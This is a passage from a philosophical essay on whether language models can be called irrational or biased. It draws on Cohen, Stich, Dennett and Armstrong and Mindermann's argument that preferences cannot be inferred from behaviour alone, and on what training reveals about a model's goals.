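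The choices form a circle only with some weights. If one order had a weight above one half, every choice would follow it, so whether a particular model chooses in a circle has to be tested. Goldstein thinks such failures may make models too incoherent to have beliefs and desires, but he leaves open a way to attribute some beliefs and desires to them. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier choices and stay consistent with them, so there might be an agent that lasts only as long as the conversation. A framing effect found across separate conversations would then be a disagreement between two agents, like the one between the two groups of students.

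### Can an experiment show that anyone is irrational?

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen answered no. He argued that norms of reasoning get their authority from people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good, which we collect and build into a consistent system. A psychological theory of how people are able to reason has to account for the same intuitions, so the normative and psychological theories must agree, and people's underlying competence cannot be irrational. Similarly, any English speaker can stumble over a sentence, but it would make little sense to say that English speakers in general have the wrong grammar.

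Cohen accepted that people give wrong answers. He attributed some to genuine illusions that interfere with their competence, and others to a lack of education in mathematics. In the remaining cases, he thought the psychologists had misapplied a norm or chosen the wrong one.

The philosopher Stephen Stich had already attacked Cohen's starting point in a 1980 paper with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. Many people would accept the gambler's fallacy even after reflection, and Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught it. If a rule can fit people's considered intuitions and still be bad, fitting them is not what makes a rule good. People's competence could then contain errors that experiments could find.

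Cohen's argument protects machines from the charge of bias less than it protects people. The norms come from human intuitions, so a machine's competence need not match them. Someone could try to guarantee a match by deriving separate norms from the machine's own considered answers. Stich's reply is even more persuasive here, because a developer could train a model to defend the gambler's fallacy however long it reflected, and the model would still gain nothing by betting on tails after a run of heads.

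Stich also disputed Dennett's view that believers must be rational. In one of his examples, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change instead of 13. We can easily say that he mistakenly believes he has given the right change. Dennett answered that there may be no exact fact about which false belief caused such an error, and that to explain it we have to look at how the person's mind works.

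Dennett's view fits the battery problem, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every part of the correct calculation and then answered with the misleading rate. It seems reasonable to say that the model had the relevant information, but calling its answer a false belief would not explain why it failed to combine the parts. Cohen would probably say that the model had the competence and performed badly. Goldstein's argument instead gives a reason to doubt that a system with enough errors of this kind has beliefs at all. On Stich's position, the model could have beliefs and still make this error.

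### One pattern of choice and several sets of preferences

Even if a machine has preferences, its behaviour may not reveal them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, divided an agent into a reward function R, which says how much it wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. If π is everything the agent would do in every situation, then

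p(R) = π

An observer can see only the agent's policy, π. Any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly that policy, and any bias is in the planner. The observer therefore can't tell from π alone which choices come from preferences and which from biases.

Suppose a model chooses the sure programme in the disease problem when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. The table shows four explanations and the reward for every option under each one.

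| Explanation | Sure, "saved" | Gamble, "saved" | Sure, "die" | Gamble, "die" | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward |
| Fixed habit, with no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Makes these two choices regardless |
| Biased, with a reward for lives | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Takes the higher reward, unless the word "die" makes it gamble |

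All four agents make the same choices. The rational agent has no bias, because it wants the safe option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The anti-rational agent always chooses what it least wants. The agent with a fixed habit wants nothing, which is what the sceptic says of language models. Only the last agent has the framing effect that psychologists describe.

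More observations would not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit any new behaviour. If the model stopped gambling when the gamble became worse, we could add that to the habit or to the rational agent's rewards. We also cannot rely on simplicity to choose between the explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that ones such as the first three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Once we have described the behaviour, we need only add "and it wants exactly that" or "and it wants nothing". Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost no complexity. The explanation with a real bias must also separate preferences from errors, so it is probably more complicated.

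### Which assumptions help, and does training supply them?

People settle such cases by assuming more than they observe. If we assume that agents usually get what they want in easy cases, we can rule out the anti-rational agent. If we assume that they care about outcomes and not about the words describing them, we can also rule out the rational agent with unusual preferences about wording. This second assumption is the principle of invariance. We have to assume that invariance is the right standard for the model, because the experiment does not show that it is.

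Another way to decide whether conflicting choices are errors is to ask the agent. The people who gave conflicting answers to the two versions of the disease problem also wanted to be consistent, which is a good reason to treat their conflicting answers as errors. A model may also write that it wants to be consistent, but its statements are behaviour too, and a habit could produce them. Treating them as evidence of what the model wants requires assuming that its reports are sincere and reliable.

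With machines, unlike people, we also know what the training rewarded. Developers trained the network in Schubert and colleagues' experiment to increase its winnings on slot machines. It would be a strange coincidence if this training made the network good at winning because it wanted to lose and always failed. Knowing how the network was trained therefore gives us good evidence against the anti-rational explanation.

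The reward used in training is limited evidence of what the trained network wants. Suppose a network learns to choose between two machines, and the left one pays more in every training episode. A network that sought money and one that always went left would earn the same reward. They would choose differently only if someone moved the better machine to the right, and even then the difference would not prove that either network wants anything, because training can strengthen a habit without creating an internal state that represents a goal.

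Language models are an even harder case because each stage of their training has its own target. If a model gambles with lives only when the question mentions deaths, this may count as a success at predicting what people write but a failure by a later target. We could know all the targets and still not know which of them, if any, the finished model has adopted.

Agents with explicit goals are an easier case. *AI Wellbeing* describes software characters built on a language model, one of which began with a written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program used the characters' goals to decide what they should pay attention to. If a change of wording led such a character to abandon its party, we would have some reason to call that an error, because the goal is written down and the program visibly uses it. Researchers could look for something similar in an ordinary model by changing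 a suspected goal inside it and checking whether the model's choices change accordingly. They would still have to assume that a state which guides choices in this way is a preference, but they would not be relying on behaviour alone.
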